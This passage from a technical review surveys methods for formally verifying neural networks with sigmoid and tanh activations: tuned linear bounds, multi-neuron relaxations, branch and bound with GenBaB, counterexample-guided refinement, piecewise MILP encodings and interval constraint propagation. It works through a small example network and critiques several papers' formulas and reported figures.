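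In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues implemented all the competing rules in the same language, so differences in the results mostly reflect the choice of lines. On each of 22 sigmoid networks with non-negative weights, NeWise had the largest average radius, beating the better of VeriNet and DeepCert by between 2.5% and 61%. These networks classified about 90% of MNIST images correctly but only about 40% of CIFAR-10 images, so requiring non-negative weights may reduce accuracy too much on harder tasks.

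The abstract gives a higher figure, an improvement of up to 251%. This is the increase in the standard deviation of the certified radii on one tanh network, from 0.0008 to 0.0027, not in their average. The standard deviation does not measure how large the radii are, though Zhang and colleagues may be right that a large one shows that a method responds to differences between images. The main text also gives only standard deviations for networks with one hidden layer, where their gradient method applies.

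Most trained networks have weights of both signs, and for these the theorem gives no guarantee:

| Networks with mixed weights | NeWise's average radius against the better of VeriNet and DeepCert |
|---|---|
| 10 of the 11 convolutional networks | 0.6% to 6% larger |
| The remaining one, with eight layers, on MNIST | 35% larger |
| 9 fully connected networks | 7% to 12% smaller |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks are more likely to be monotonic because each layer reuses the same few weights. They did not test this explanation.

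### Tangent points from sampled inputs

All these rules start from a computed interval [l, u], which in deeper layers is wider than the true range of the pre-activation. *DualApp* measures how this excess grows in a worked example with two hidden layers. With endpoint-slope lines, the intervals in the second hidden layer were 15% and 21% too wide, and both output intervals were 72% too wide. With tangents through the opposite endpoints, the intervals were 14% and 17% too wide in the second hidden layer, and 67% and 49% too wide at the outputs.

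Making a line tight at u doesn't help if the pre-activation never gets near u. DualApp therefore runs the network on inputs from the region and records each neuron's smallest and largest pre-activation, which gives a second interval inside the true range. The upper line is the tangent at the largest recorded value, and the lower line is the tangent at the smallest. If one of the lines must be a chord, DualApp draws it over the wide interval. If a tangent is not valid over the wide interval, DualApp uses the tangent through the opposite endpoint instead. Because every line is valid over the wide interval, the recorded values affect how tight the lines are but not whether they are sound.

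The printed formulas for upper lines contain an error at this last step. They use a replacement tangent through the left end of the narrow interval, but soundness requires the left end of the wide one. For example, if the wide interval is [−2, 2] and the narrow one is [−1, 0.4], the printed formula gives a line whose height at z = −2 is 0.033, which is below the sigmoid's value of 0.119.

DualApp can find the narrow interval in two ways. One is to run the network on random inputs. The other is, for each neuron, to move the original input one step along the sign of that neuron's gradient and one step in the opposite direction, then clip both results to the allowed region.

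On the example network, a thousand random inputs would come close to all four corners of the square. DualApp would then use tangents near ±1.9 and prove only that f is at most about 0.54. This bound is slightly better than NeWise's but still too loose to prove the property, because the worst case for f lies well inside the range of each neuron.

With many inputs, random sampling can greatly underestimate a neuron's range. If a neuron adds 784 pixels with equal weights, and each pixel varies independently and uniformly, the variations mostly cancel, and a thousand samples cover only about 7% of the neuron's true range. Yet the paper justifies sampling on the grounds that the sampled interval should be close to the true range. In effect, DualApp makes its lines tight at the pre-activations that ordinary inputs produce. That may still be a good choice when no single input can push all the neurons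 to their extremes together.

On 17 sigmoid networks, with 1,000 samples for each image, DualApp had a larger average radius than all four competitors in every case but one, where NeWise's was 3% larger. The gain over the best competitor was mostly between 0.5% and 4%, with one case of 19%. Among the competitors, NeWise did best on convolutional networks and VeriNet on most of the fully connected ones, whereas DualApp did well on both kinds. The sampling takes extra time, so on a four-layer MNIST network DualApp took 15 seconds per image, and the others took about one second.

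### Tuning the slopes by gradient

A verifier can also search for the lines that give the best final bound. α-CROWN, an extension of CROWN, does this for ReLU. The lower line for a ReLU neuron whose interval crosses zero can have any slope α between 0 and 1, and α-CROWN adjusts all these slopes by gradient steps. This is easy for ReLU because every such line passes through the origin. When the slope of a tangent to the sigmoid changes, its intercept must change too.

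The method in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, called α-sig, handles this with the formula given earlier for the intercept of a tangent with a given slope. The paper writes that formula in terms of the tangent point t, where σ′(t) = α. Multiplying out σ′ gives

α(e^t + e^(−t) + 2) = 1, so cosh(t) = 1/(2α) − 1.

Two points on the curve have the same slope, one on each side of zero. Upper lines use the positive one, t = cosh⁻¹(1/(2α) − 1), and lower lines use −t. The intercepts are

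β_U = σ(t) − αt and β_L = σ(−t) + αt.

Each line then has one free parameter, its slope α, and is valid as long as α stays within the useful range described earlier, which is 0.105 to 0.204 on [−2, 2]. α-sig computes both limits of this range for every neuron before the search begins, using repeated quadratic approximations to find the steeper limit.

Each round of the search then takes four steps:

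- Substitute backward through the network, using the sign of each coefficient to decide whether the neuron needs its upper or lower line.
- Compute the bound and its gradient with respect to all the slopes.
- Move the slopes in the direction that improves the bound.
- Reset any slope that has left its limits to the nearest allowed value.

A coefficient can change sign during the search, so α-sig repeats the first step in every round. Each round gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any point.

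Differentiating β_U = σ(t) − αt gives dβ_U/dα = −t, because the terms in dt/dα cancel. The height of the upper line at a fixed pre-activation z therefore changes with α at the rate z − t. If t is larger than z, making the line steeper lowers it at z and moves t down towards z. The search thus moves each tangent point towards the pre-activation at the current worst-case input, where the line has to be tight.

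In the example network, symmetry allows both neurons to use the same slope. The bound on f is

2α + 2β_U − 1,

and its derivative is 2(1 − t). The minimum is at t = 1, where α = σ′(1) = 0.1966. This lies within the limits and gives f ≤ 0.4621, the exact maximum. Starting from the endpoint slope with a step size of 0.02, the bound falls from 0.552 to 0.490 and then to 0.472. Two steps are enough to prove the property.

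The paper is unreliable in one case, on intervals where the chord is a valid bound. It correctly treats the chord's slope as the only one worth using, but its printed test compares pre-activations instead of values of σ. This test can never succeed, because the sigmoid's slope is always below 1. The algorithm also takes every intercept from the tangent formula. On [−3, −1] this gives the upper line an intercept of 0.659, whereas the chord's is 0.380. The line is still sound but far too high, so an implementation should use the chord's intercept in this case.

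The experiments compared α-sig with α-CROWN on randomly generated networks with four sigmoid layers. The task was to find the best lower bound on the sum of the outputs, with every input between −1 and 1, and both methods ran for 300 steps. In one of the two experiments, all the networks drew their weights from the same distribution:

| Neurons per layer | Networks with a tighter bound from α-sig | Change in the bound |
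|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 of 5 | −33% to +18% |
| 10 | 3 of 5 | −3% to +28% |
| 50 | 5 of 5 | +0.5% to +1.3% |
| 100 | 5 of 5 | +0.5% to +0.7% |
| 500 | 5 of 5 | about +1% |
| 1,000 | 5 of 5 | +0.1% to +0.2% |

In the other experiment, the weights became smaller from one network to the next, and α-CROWN's bounds were up to 32% better on the small networks. The paper attributes this to α-CROWN computing tighter pre-activation intervals than α-sig, which used plain interval propagation. A needlessly wide interval can make even the best possible line worse than an ordinary line on a narrow interval.

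α-sig was much faster, at 0.1 seconds against 37 for the smallest networks and 10 seconds against 83 for the largest. Part of this difference must come from the extra work that α-CROWN does on the intervals. Combining α-CROWN's intervals with α-sig's lines is the obvious next step, and the paper names it as future work. Because the networks were random and the task had no threshold, the experiments do not show how many more properties α-sig would prove on trained networks.

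### Two settings for the whole network

In *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*, König, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tune far fewer numbers. Their method replaces CROWN's binary search for tangent points. For an upper line, it first tries the tangent at a starting point s. If that tangent is not valid, it multiplies the point by a factor ψ greater than 1 and tries again until it finds a valid one. All neurons in the network share the same s and ψ.

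On [−2, 2], with starting point s = 0.5 and multiplier ψ = 1.5, the method tries 0.5, 0.75 and 1.125. The last is valid and, with the mirror-image lower line, gives f ≤ 0.464. With s = 1, the first attempt is valid and gives the exact maximum. Lower lines work similarly, with a negative starting point. The paper also gives them a negative multiplier, but this must be a mistake, since the point would change sign at every step.

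König and colleagues choose the settings with SMAC, a general program for tuning algorithm parameters. SMAC fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next settings to try. For each query, it tries 150 combinations of settings and keeps the one that gives the best final bound. This requires no gradients, but the verifier has to compute the whole network's bounds 150 times.

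They tested four networks at four radii each, with 100 images per radius. The baseline was CROWN, with gradient tuning of the slopes for the sigmoid networks only, because the tool did not support it for tanh. The average bound on the margin improved in 14 of the 16 combinations. The largest change was from −15.6 to −5.5, which the paper reports as 184% because it divides by the new value.

Improving a bound from −15.6 to −5.5 doesn't prove anything, since a certificate requires a positive margin. Over all 1,600 queries, the number of certificates rose only from 252 to 260. The method gained most at large radii, where the bounds were too loose to be rescued, and least at small radii, where the baseline already worked well. (The MNIST results for radii 0.3 and 0.12 look as if they have been swapped, because the baseline certifies three images at the larger radius and none at the smaller one.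 This does not affect the totals.)

König and colleagues also found that their tangent points cluster around particular values in each layer much more than CROWN's do. They take this as a hint that there is an optimal region for tangent points. But the method itself produces some of this clustering. When a neuron's input interval lies to the right of zero, every tangent at a positive point is a valid upper line, so all such neurons get the same tangent point s.

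### The limit on single-neuron lines

A verifier that encloses each neuron separately can't remove all the error, however well it tunes its lines. A small change to the example network shows why. If x₂ is fixed at 0 and x₁ ranges over [−2, 2], both pre-activations equal x₁, so f = σ(x₁) − σ(x₁) = 0 everywhere.

Any upper line on [−2, 2] must lie on or above the sigmoid at −2 and at 0.917, so at zero it must be at least as high as the segment joining those two points of the curve, which is 0.527 high there. By symmetry, any lower line is at most 0.473 high at zero. At x₁ = 0, the upper line for the first neuron minus the lower line for the second is therefore at least 0.054, so no choice of lines can prove a smaller bound. Least-area lines already achieve this bound to within rounding, so tuning their slopes cannot meaningfully improve it.

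The same limit applies to any method that encloses one neuron at a time, including those that use several lines on each side. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* calls it the convex relaxation barrier. For a single neuron, the tightest convex enclosure is the region between the lowest concave function above the curve and the highest convex function below it. This region includes outputs slightly above and below the curve for the same pre-activation. Separate enclosures therefore allow the first neuron's output to be above the curve while the second's is below it, even if the neurons are copies of each other.

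The limit does not loosen the bound on the original example network. The worst case there is at pre-activations of ±1, where the tightest enclosure touches the curve, so single-neuron lines give the exact maximum. For many other networks the bound is not exact, especially for deep ones, where small errors add up.

### Bounds on several neurons together

A multi-neuron relaxation adds inequalities that involve two or more neurons at once. With a₁ and a₂ for the outputs of two neurons and λ₁ and λ₂ for the slopes of their existing lines, a typical one is

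(a₁ − λ₁z₁) − (a₂ − λ₂z₂) ≤ d.

In the modified example, z₁ = z₂ and the slopes are equal, so the inequality becomes a₁ − a₂ ≤ d. The best value of d is 0, which removes the error. Other inequalities of this kind use a plus sign between the brackets or reverse both signs.

The verifier has to find a d for which it can prove the inequality. The 2026 paper divides the range of each selected neuron into parts, bounds the left-hand side for every combination of parts, and takes the weakest result as d. In the modified example, dividing both ranges at zero lowers the bound from 0.055 to 0.041. The division is necessary because an inequality derived only from the original lines would add no new constraint. The verifier then keeps one inequality for the whole region and does not have to treat the parts as separate cases.

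The number of inequalities grows quickly with the size of the group. Two neurons have four sign patterns, three have 20 and four have 72. Earlier tools generated such bounds for every neuron, which can take too long on a large network. The 2026 method, PMNR, selects only two or three neurons from one layer and uses ordinary lines for all the others. It scores each neuron by estimating how much the output bounds depend on that neuron's enclosure, then takes the highest-scoring neurons from the layer with the highest total score. Linear programming then uses the new inequalities to narrow the intervals of all the neurons. The resulting bounds are never looser than those from the single-neuron lines PMNR starts with.

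The paper tested PMNR inside Marabou, an SMT-based verifier that normally gets its bounds from DeepPoly. PMNR replaced DeepPoly only in the first round, because using it in every round would have taken too long. Two of the test networks had activations that are not piecewise linear. One combined six layers of LeakyReLU, a version of ReLU with a small positive slope below zero, with three sigmoid layers and one ReLU layer. The other combined ReLU with multiplication and softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities. Each network had 36 queries and a time limit of just under four hours per query:

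| First-round bounds | LeakyReLU–sigmoid: solved | Average time | ReLU–multiplication–softmax: solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 18 | 19 s | 10 | 46 s |
| PMNR | 27 | 22 s | 29 | 54 s |
| Multi-neuron bounds for nearly all neurons | 18 | 50 s | 36 | 6,485 s |

"Solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples, and the averages cover only solved queries. On the sigmoid network, PMNR solved 50% more queries than DeepPoly in almost the same average time. Generating bounds for nearly all the neurons did not help on that network. On the other network, it solved every query, but the average time was more than 100 times as long.

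This is a small test. All 36 queries on the sigmoid network concern the same MNIST image at four radii, and only three of the network's ten hidden layers use sigmoids. The test also compares against DeepPoly's fixed lines, which are loose for sigmoids. With tuned lines such as α-sig's, some of those nine extra queries might not have needed multi-neuron bounds.

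## Splitting an activation's range when one pair of lines is too loose

A verifier can get tighter bounds than one pair of lines per neuron allows by dividing a neuron's pre-activation interval and drawing new lines on each part. Each part becomes a separate case, and the property holds if the verifier proves it in every case. Branch and bound repeats this step, bounding each case, discarding those it has proved and splitting the rest again. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* explains that verifiers tighten their bounds as far as they can before splitting because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

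### Why ReLU splits are exact and sigmoid splits are not

Splitting a ReLU neuron at zero leaves no error in its enclosure, but a sigmoid is still curved on both halves. With a pair of parallel lines on each part of [−2, 2], the largest vertical gap between the lines is as follows:

| Equal parts | ReLU | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.012 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.003 |

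Splitting the sigmoid at zero removes only a quarter of the gap. After that, each halving of a part makes its gap about four times smaller, though never zero. On a part of width h to one side of zero, the gap is at most 0.096h²/8, because |σ″| is at most 0.096.

Branch and bound can be complete for ReLU but not for sigmoid. Once a verifier has split every ReLU neuron, each case is a linear program that a solver can settle exactly. With sigmoids, every case keeps some approximation error. If the network's true maximum is below the limit, fine enough splitting will still prove the property in principle, because the errors eventually become smaller than the margin. If the maximum is above the limit, running the real network on the worst input from each case will eventually find a violation as the cases get finer. The process runs forever only if the maximum exactly equals the limit.

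For this reason, the developers of PyRAT, a verifier that handles both kinds of activation, claim completeness only for ReLU networks. Their description of the tool appears in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

### The example network in four cases

In the example network, both pre-activations range over [−2, 2]. We split each at zero and enclose each half with its chord and midpoint tangent:

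- on [0, 2], the upper line is 0.197z + 0.534 and the lower line is 0.190z + 0.5;
- on [−2, 0], the upper line is 0.190z + 0.5 and the lower line is 0.197z + 0.466.

Subtracting the lower line for z₂ = x₁ − x₂ from the upper line for z₁ = x₁ + x₂ gives a bound for each case:

| Case | Upper bound on f | Maximum on the square | True maximum in the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | 0.393x₂ + 0.069 | 0.462 | 0.462 |
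| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | 0.006x₁ + 0.387x₂ + 0.034 | 0.428 | 0.381 |
| z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | −0.006x₁ + 0.387x₂ + 0.034 | 0.428 | 0.381 |
| z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | 0.381x₂ | 0.381 | 0 |

All four bounds are below 0.48, which proves the property. The largest equals the true maximum, partly by luck, because the midpoint tangents touch the curve at ±1, where the worst case lies. The endpoint tangents already gave 0.463 without splitting. Splitting does not help with every choice of lines. DeepPoly would draw the same upper line on [0, 2] as on [−2, 2], and the same lower line on [−2, 0], so its bound in the top row would stay at 0.552.

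The bound in the last row is loose for a different reason. It takes the maximum over the whole square, although the case covers only inputs with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, which forces x₂ to be negative or zero. A verifier can use these conditions without giving up backward substitution. Within the case, −(x₁ + x₂) and x₁ − x₂ are both non-negative, so adding any non-negative multiple of them keeps the upper bound valid. With a multiple of 0.190 for each, the bound becomes

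0.381x₂ − 0.190(x₁ + x₂) + 0.190(x₁ − x₂) = 0,

which is the true maximum. These multiples are Lagrange multipliers, and a verifier can tune them by gradient along with the slopes of the lines.

### GenBaB: which neuron to split

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* presents GenBaB, which applies this procedure to sigmoid, tanh and many other functions. It first bounds the undivided problem with tuned lines. If that doesn't prove the property, it keeps a pool of open cases, each described by the pre-activation intervals of all the neurons. In each round it takes cases from the pool, chooses a neuron and a splitting point for each, and bounds the two resulting cases using multipliers for the new conditions. It drops the cases it can prove and returns the others to the pool. A graphics processor handles many cases at once.

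The choice of neuron strongly affects how much a split tightens the bound. In the previous section's example, g = 7σ(z₁) − σ(z₂), the property is g > 0 and the least-area lines give a lower bound of −0.075. Splitting the neuron with weight 7 at zero raises the lower bound to −0.021 on one half and 0.307 on the other. Splitting the second neuron instead raises it to −0.048 on one half and leaves it at −0.075 on the other.

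One more split, at −1, completes the proof. The part with z₁ in [−2, −1] has a lower bound of 0.228. For z₁ in [−1, 0], the midpoint tangent alone gives −0.352, which is worse than the bound before any splitting. The tangent is tight on [−1, 0] but far below the curve at z₁ = −2, and the minimum over the whole square is at an input where z₁ = −2. Splitting can therefore make the bound worse unless the condition that defines each part is also used. Here, using z₁ ≥ −1 with a multiplier of 1.44 raises the bound to 1.089.

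Trying every split like this would take too long in a large network, since each trial needs its own backward pass. GenBaB uses an estimate instead, called Bound Propagation with Shortcuts. During the initial run it stores, for every neuron, a lower and an upper linear bound on the pre-activation in terms of the network's inputs. To score a split, it

- redraws the lines of the functions that take this neuron's pre-activation as input;
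- updates the output bound as far back as this pre-activation;
- replaces the pre-activation by its stored bound in the inputs, skipping all the layers in between;
- takes the worst value over the input region.

In a network with one hidden layer, nothing lies in between, so the estimate equals the bound before any multipliers are applied. An older heuristic for ReLU networks stops one layer before the split neuron and drops the remaining linear terms, so it is faster but less accurate.

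GenBaB also saves time by updating only the interval of the neuron it splits. It doesn't recompute the intervals in later layers, even though doing so would often narrow them.

### GenBaB: where to split

The best splitting point for a sigmoid is not always zero. GenBaB looks for the point p that minimises the total area between the lines on [l, p] and [p, u]. It computes these points in advance for a grid of intervals and saves them in a table. During verification it looks up the nearest interval, or splits in the middle if the table has no valid entry. Building the table took 49 seconds for a sigmoid model and 55 seconds for a tanh model, and each table serves every query on its model.

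On [−2, 2], with least-area lines on each part, splitting at about 1.2 or, by symmetry, −1.2 gives the smallest total area, 0.151. The area is 0.163 for a split at zero and 0.218 with no split. For the example network, however, the split at zero gives a better final bound, so area is again only a rough guide. The worst case has z₁ = 1. A split at 1.2 leaves this point in the long part [−2, 1.2], where the upper line is the same as on [−2, 2].

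### Results with and without splitting

The first set of experiments used the first 100 MNIST test images on networks that earlier papers had also tested. For networks named by size, the name gives the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer. ConvSmall is a small convolutional network. VeriNet, which also splits neurons, was not run on ConvSmall because its solver needs a commercial licence for larger models.

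| Network | Radius | VeriNet | Tuned lines, no splitting | GenBaB | Not refuted by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 0.015 | 65 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 0.012 | 81 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| Sigmoid 9×100 | 0.015 | 56 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Sigmoid ConvSmall | 0.014 | – | 84 | 92 | 97 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 0.006 | 31 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| Tanh 6×200 | 0.002 | 30 | 72 | 78 | 97 |
| Tanh 9×100 | 0.006 | 16 | 58 | 59 | 96 |
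| Tanh ConvSmall | 0.005 | – | 69 | 75 | 98 |

Across the eight networks, splitting raised the number of proofs from 553 to 585 out of 800 queries. An attack ruled out only another 34, leaving 181 unresolved. The paper suggests that splitting has little effect on some of these networks because their initial bounds are too loose, possibly because the networks were not trained for robustness.

The gains were larger on CIFAR-10 networks that had been trained against attacks, with a radius of 1/255 and a limit of 300 seconds. Here the experimenters removed the queries that plain CROWN could already prove and those that an attack could refute, then kept 100 per network:

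| Network | No splitting | Simple splitting | Better neuron choice | Better splitting points too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sigmoid 4×500 | 16 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 43 | 44 | 63 | 64 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 39 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Tanh 4×100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Simple splitting chooses the neuron with a version of the older ReLU heuristic and always cuts its interval in the middle. This raises the number of proofs from 157 to 180 out of 600. The better choice of neuron raises it to 251, and the table of splitting points adds only four more. The table helps more with functions that bend more often. On a network with sine activations, the better choice of neuron raises the number of proofs from 9 to 56, and the table then raises it to 60.

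Because of the filtering, these percentages are not success rates for ordinary images. They do show that splitting can roughly double the number of hard queries proved on a small network, and that it helps less on wider ones. Splitting also gave only small gains on LSTMs, which combine sigmoids, tanh and products. For an LSTM that reads an MNIST image in seven strips, it raised the number of proofs from 82 to 84, compared with 63 for Prover.

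### Adding pieces only where a counterexample fails

A verifier can also use a failed proof to choose where to refine. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* takes this approach because refining every sigmoid too eagerly produces more cases than a solver can handle. Its queries join two networks. A generator uses a few hidden variables to change an image, for example by adding fog, and a classifier labels the result. The verifier must prove that the label stays the same for all hidden variables within a distance δ of the centre. The generator has one sigmoid for each output value, so an MNIST query contains 784 sigmoids and a CIFAR-10 query contains 3,072.

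The method starts with one pair of lines per sigmoid and passes the problem to Marabou, which treats the ReLU neurons exactly. If Marabou finds no counterexample, the property is proved. Otherwise it returns a value for every neuron's pre-activation and output. The method then compares each sigmoid's output q with σ(p), the correct output for its pre-activation p. If the two match for every sigmoid, the counterexample is genuine. If q is too high, the method adds an upper bound made of two straight segments that meet at (p, σ(p)). If q is too low, it adds a lower bound of the same kind. Two segments are always enough to exclude the wrong point without cutting off any of the curve.

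Suppose the example network starts with DeepPoly's lines, which allow f to reach 0.552. One possible counterexample is (1, 1), where z₂ = 0 and the lower line allows the second sigmoid to output 0.329 instead of 0.5. The tightest new lower bound through (0, 0.5) has slope 0.25 to the left of zero and 0.190 to the right. If Marabou returns (0, 1) instead, the pre-activations are 1 and −1, and a single tangent is a valid bound at each. Adding these two tangents lowers the bound on f to 0.462 and proves the property in one round. The number of rounds can therefore depend on which counterexample the solver returns.

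NeVer shrinks every cell after each failure, but this loop refines only incorrectly assigned sigmoids. It adds at most 30 new bounds in the first refinement and doubles that limit in each later one. In a test on 20 queries, these settings solved all 20. Starting with a limit of 50 and doubling it solved 19, because the larger problems took the solver longer.

*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* compares three methods. Its main experiments searched for the largest δ that each could certify, in steps of 0.02 with 20 minutes per step, averaged over 100 images. They covered ten pairs of generator and classifier, with a shearing distortion for MNIST and fog for CIFAR-10. On the first MNIST pair, DeepPoly alone certified 0.104, treating the ReLU neurons exactly raised this to 0.139, and refining the sigmoids raised it to 0.157. Refinement increased the certified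 δ on all ten pairs, by roughly 5% to 13% over the exact treatment of ReLU alone, but 65% to 86% of the total improvement over DeepPoly came from the ReLU neurons. Average times for the largest certified δ rose from 8–76 seconds to 58–192 seconds.

### A certificate count that cannot be right

The refinement loop can start from tighter bounds as well. A further experiment combined it with PRIMA, a verifier that bounds groups of neurons together, on the four MNIST sigmoid networks that GenBaB later used:

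| Network | PRIMA | PRIMA with refinement | GenBaB | Not refuted by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×100 | 52 | 65 | 71 | 93 |
| 6×200 | 65 | 75 | 83 | 99 |
| 9×100 | 57 | 96 | 62 | 92 |
| ConvSmall | 56 | 63 | 92 | 97 |

On the 9×100 network, the refinement method reportedly proved robustness for 96 images, but *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* reports that at most 92 could be robust, because an attack succeeded on the others. If both experiments used the same images and radius, at least four of the 96 results are wrong. The method has been proved sound, so the error is presumably in one of the programs it was built from, but nobody seems to have identified it.

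The other three rows show plausible gains, although the size of the 6×200 gain depends on the baseline. PRIMA's developers had reported 73 proofs for that network, compared with 65 in this rerun, and the refinement adds only two to the higher figure. GenBaB proved more than the refinement method on all three networks. However, GenBaB had a graphics processor, while the refinement method had 16 processor threads and 30 minutes per query, so the comparison also depends on computing resources.

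### Segments that a mixed-integer solver selects

Instead of adding pieces one at a time, a verifier can give each sigmoid several pieces at the start and let a mixed-integer linear programming solver search through the combinations. Suppose that piece i covers pre-activations from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ and approximates the sigmoid by mᵢz + cᵢ with an error of at most eᵢ. Each piece gets a binary variable bᵢ, which is 1 if the solver selects that piece, and its own copy vᵢ of the pre-activation. The constraints are

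b₁ + … + b_k = 1,

z = v₁ + … + v_k, with bᵢtᵢ₋₁ ≤ vᵢ ≤ bᵢtᵢ,

|a − Σ(mᵢvᵢ + cᵢbᵢ)| ≤ Σ eᵢbᵢ,

where a is the neuron's output. The first constraint selects exactly one piece. For every other piece bᵢ = 0, so vᵢ is 0 as well and the piece drops out. The solver maximises the network's output subject to these constraints. It begins by letting the binary variables take fractional values, then splits on them when necessary, so this is branch and bound again with the splitting points fixed in advance.

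ReLU neurons can also represent the pieces. A continuous piecewise linear function that starts with slope m₀ and has slope mᵢ after its breakpoint tᵢ can be written as

y₁ + m₀(z − t₁) + (m₁ − m₀)ReLU(z − t₁) + (m₂ − m₁)ReLU(z − t₂) + …,

where y₁ is its value at t₁. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* uses this fact to connect its approximations to existing ReLU verifiers. A sigmoid with five pieces needs four ReLU terms, and the verifier has to add the approximation error separately.

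Placing the breakpoints well can make the enclosure much tighter without adding pieces. In the modified example with x₂ = 0, f is always zero, but single-neuron lines cannot prove a bound below 0.054. A mixed-integer solver enforces that both pre-activations are equal, so its bound on f is the largest gap between the lines on any one piece. Splitting [−2, 2] into three equal pieces, with breakpoints at ±0.67, gives a bound of 0.021. Moving the breakpoints to ±1.05 lowers the bound to 0.011, slightly better than with four equal pieces. The middle piece can be long because the sigmoid is nearly straight around zero.

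The 2026 method automates this choice with dynamic programming, which builds the best approximation from solutions to smaller problems. For each neuron, it evaluates the activation at points on a grid and finds the smallest error achievable with one piece, two pieces and so on. It uses bounds on the derivative to account for values between grid points. The resulting table shows how much error each extra piece would remove for that neuron.

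The method distributes a fixed number of pieces over the network to minimise a weighted sum of the neurons' errors. A proof shows that the total error is at most this sum. In g, an error in the neuron with weight 7 counts seven times as much as the same error in the other neuron. Minimising the sum with a fixed number of pieces is a form of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items that fit within a size limit. The problem is NP-hard in general, but dynamic programming solves it efficiently when the number of pieces is moderate.

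This preparation can take longer than verification on a small network, though a verifier can reuse the result for many queries. The paper says that up to five pieces already approximate sigmoid and tanh well, so better placement may help little with these functions. It also suggests that its placement method could give GenBaB better splitting points, but GenBaB's results leave little room for improvement on sigmoid and tanh networks.

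In the distribution-shift experiments, giving every sigmoid a fine set of pieces from the start was much slower than adding pieces after spurious counterexamples. Those networks had hundreds or thousands of sigmoids. Fixing the pieces in advance may still be practical for networks with only a few.

### Sigmoids in the verification competitions

The annual competition gives little information about how well these methods work on smooth networks. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues listed sigmoid in four of the 25 benchmarks and tanh in none. Every network with sigmoids also used other nonlinear functions:

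| Benchmark | Task | Track | Tools entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NN4Sys | database indexing, size estimates and video streaming | regular | all seven |
| Dist Shift | digit recognition after a learned distortion | regular | α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV |
| ml4acopf | operating an electricity grid | extended | α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, NNV, SobolBox |
| Yolo | finding objects in images | extended | α,β-CROWN, PyRAT |

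The Dist Shift benchmark comes from the Marabou team and uses the same kind of query as the refinement experiments, with a generator that shears MNIST digits. A tool can enter a benchmark without handling its sigmoids. Its developers describe nnenum as a verifier for ReLU networks, so it presumably attempted only part of NN4Sys. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling, and its developers say that its "safe" answers are unsound.

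α,β-CROWN, which includes GenBaB, won overall, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. This ranking mostly reflects performance on ReLU networks, because the final score weights every benchmark equally.

The 2023 version of ml4acopf has 23 queries. An attack refuted one, and GenBaB proved the other 22. It proved 16 without any splitting, and 21 when it split only ReLU neurons, using its own heuristic to choose them. Splitting the sigmoids, sines and products as well therefore added only one proof.

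The organisers scheduled the 2026 results for 24 and 25 July in Lisbon (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*). The 2025 benchmarks include no purely sigmoid or tanh networks, so comparisons on such networks need other test sets, such as the MNIST networks above.

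## Solvers that work with the exact function

The methods described so far mostly replace each sigmoid with an enclosure and then analyze that enclosure. A solver can instead keep the equation a = σ(z) and use it to rule out values of a and z that cannot occur together. It still computes with intervals, but it uses no fixed lines or cells, so their error doesn't limit the result.

### Narrowing ranges in both directions

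Interval constraint propagation starts with a range for every variable and a list of constraints. The solver uses each constraint to remove values that cannot satisfy it. Suppose a = σ(z), with z in [l, u] and a in [p, q]. The solver narrows the range of a to [p, q] ∩ [σ(l), σ(u)]. It also narrows the range of z to [l, u] ∩ [σ⁻¹(p), σ⁻¹(q)], where σ⁻¹(a) = ln(a/(1 − a)). Ordinary interval propagation takes only the first step.

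In the example network, the solver looks for a violation, so it adds the constraint a₁ − a₂ > 0.48. Since a₂ is at least 0.119, a₁ must exceed 0.599, and therefore z₁ > 0.402. In the same way, z₂ < −0.402. Because x₂ is at most 1, the equation z₁ = x₁ + x₂ now gives x₁ > −0.598, and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ gives x₁ < 0.598. This lowers the maximum of z₁ from 2 to 1.598, and the next round starts from there:

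| Round | Range of z₁ | Range of x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −2 to 2 | ±1 |
| 1 | 0.402 to 1.598 | ±0.598 |
| 2 | 0.611 to 1.389 | ±0.389 |
| 3 | 0.752 to 1.248 | ±0.248 |
| 4 | 0.862 to 1.138 | ±0.138 |
| 5 | 0.958 to 1.042 | ±0.042 |

In the sixth round, the range of z₁ limits a₁ to at most 0.7393, but the constraint requires a₁ to exceed 0.7407. No value of a₁ satisfies both, which proves f ≤ 0.48 without any splitting. Working backward from the violation narrows the shared input x₁ from both sides, which forward intervals cannot do.

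The method can also prove a bound below 0.054, which single-neuron lines cannot do when x₂ is fixed at 0. If the solver assumes a₁ − a₂ > 0.01, each round cuts 0.01 from each end of the outputs' common range. That range is 0.762 wide, so a contradiction appears in the 39th round.

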